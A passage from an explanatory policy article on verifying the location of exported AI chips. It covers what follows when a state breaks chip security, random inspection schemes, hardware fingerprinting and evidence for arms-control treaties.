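Such sorting is impossible when the flaw is in the silicon. The checker can keep accepting answers that may be false, or it can reject every chip of that model and penalise honest buyers. Much of that burden would fall on firms in Malaysia and Singapore, where new American rules on remote access already affect Nvidia's resellers. Martin mentions one such reseller, International Computer Concepts of Illinois, which has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia.

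### A state that publishes it to discredit the controls

A state might prefer to make the break public and argue that American controls are intrusive and useless. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist mechanisms that give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over their computers. Proof that a mechanism did not work would strengthen their case and might help a Chinese chip maker sell them alternatives.

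A state could lose a lot by publishing a break. Mulligan suggests that the checks could ease American worries about smuggling, and so help deals to sell chips to countries on good terms with both the United States and China. If the checks lose their credibility, American officials may allow fewer chip sales to Malaysia, and smugglers would then have fewer chips to divert. So a state that gets many of its chips through this smuggling has good reason not to publish. A state that can make enough chips at home, or that has found a break the maker is about to fix, has less to lose.

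The state could discredit the check without releasing its method. It could invite journalists to a data centre in Beijing and show them a chip that the American system lists as being in Singapore. This would work about as well as a technical paper and would give the maker much less help with a repair. Even a bluff might work for a while, because officials cannot easily disprove a laboratory's claim.

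If the published flaw were in the silicon, the doubt would extend to every chip of that design in every country. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, which is more than anyone would spend to restore a location check.

Officials might still give up on the check too soon. If the published method needs a good laboratory and $20,000 of work per chip, the check would keep working against a smuggler with 100 chips. It would fail against the state that published the method and any other state with similar equipment and enough need for chips. Before abandoning the check, the Commerce Department would need to know how much the break costs to apply, and a dramatic announcement is unlikely to include that figure.

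### Checks that survive a break

Breaking a chip's security does not let its owner present the chip for inspection when it is somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a check based on this, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security picks chips at random by serial number and gives their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a front company had registered 1,000 chips and moved 100 of them to China, a random request for 20 chips would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. A company that had moved all its chips would fail at the first request.

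This would be a minor nuisance for honest owners. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45 per cent each year because of faults. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a relabelled chip. The best way to confirm a chip's identity is to switch it on and request its attestation, but a break might weaken that test.

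Inspectors can visit instead, and Nvidia is combining its Fleet Intelligence tool with on-site checks, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Smugglers can evade inspections too. A 2026 indictment accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of setting out dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers in place of machines they had already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A smuggler could use an extracted key to pass the remote check and dummy servers to pass a hurried inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work.

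Remote methods, broken or not, cannot check chips in a warehouse, because a chip cannot respond until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports him saying that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

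Tee and Happel propose keeping the remote check without the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and a suitable program can turn them into a fingerprint. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many random inputs before sale, and the checker would later send one of those inputs and compare the result with the record. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs was always right.

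There is no key for a laboratory to extract and send abroad. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who found a way to run the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres of cable. Tee and Happel recognise the problem and expect that solving it would take repeated testing by people trying to cheat. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up. If somebody learned to imitate a chip's fingerprints in software, that program would spread as easily as any other.

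### Smugglers and treaty partners

Under export controls, a government wants to check chips that its adversary holds. It does not need to catch everyone. Mulligan quotes Grunewald's estimate that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models. If a location check with a known weakness stopped half of that smuggling, it would be well worth its few million dollars a year. Petrie and Aarne apply the same test to their own much stronger design, which they call secure enough if evading it costs most actors more than they would gain.

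A treaty between states to limit AI development would need more than this. Each party would hold its own chips and want to know what the other was doing with theirs. Petrie and Aarne describe a state in this position as a covert adversary, because an open breach would leave the other side nothing to verify. Such a state could put hundreds of specialists on breaking the chips' protections. It might also have helped design or make those protections, and weakened them in ways that are very hard to find.

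If the chips are also supposed to enforce the treaty by refusing forbidden work, a state might decide to break out openly. It could then assign thousands of specialists to unlocking them. Unlocking one chip might be enough to steal a secret, but evading a limit on large-scale training could require unlocking thousands or millions.

Doubt about whether a state has broken its chips can damage a treaty as much as an actual break. If a researcher publishes a break of the chips that two rival states use to prove their compliance, an honest state's reports look the same as a cheat's, and the honest state cannot clear itself by producing more. A company in Malaysia under similar suspicion can invite an inspector in, but rival states are reluctant to do that, which is the main reason Petrie and colleagues want to use chips for verification.

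Even a secret break can undermine a treaty, because a state that finds one learns that its rival could have found it too. Suppose the state thought there was a 5 per cent chance that its rival was cheating undetected. After its own laboratory finds a break, it may raise that estimate to 30 per cent, though the rival has done nothing. It may then start cheating to protect itself.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose using several independent kinds of evidence: the chips' own security features, separate devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. If each of the six had an even chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all of them 1.6 per cent of the time. If a break removed the chip's own evidence, the figure would rise to 3.1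 per cent, whereas a treaty that relied on the chip alone would have no evidence left. Real failures would be partly related, since a state that can silence its engineers may silence both the whistleblowers and the interviewees.

A state laboratory would look for breaks in the separate devices too. But their designers could put security ahead of speed, and could fit some versions to chips already in use. If a device failed, the two sides could replace it without scrapping the AI chips.
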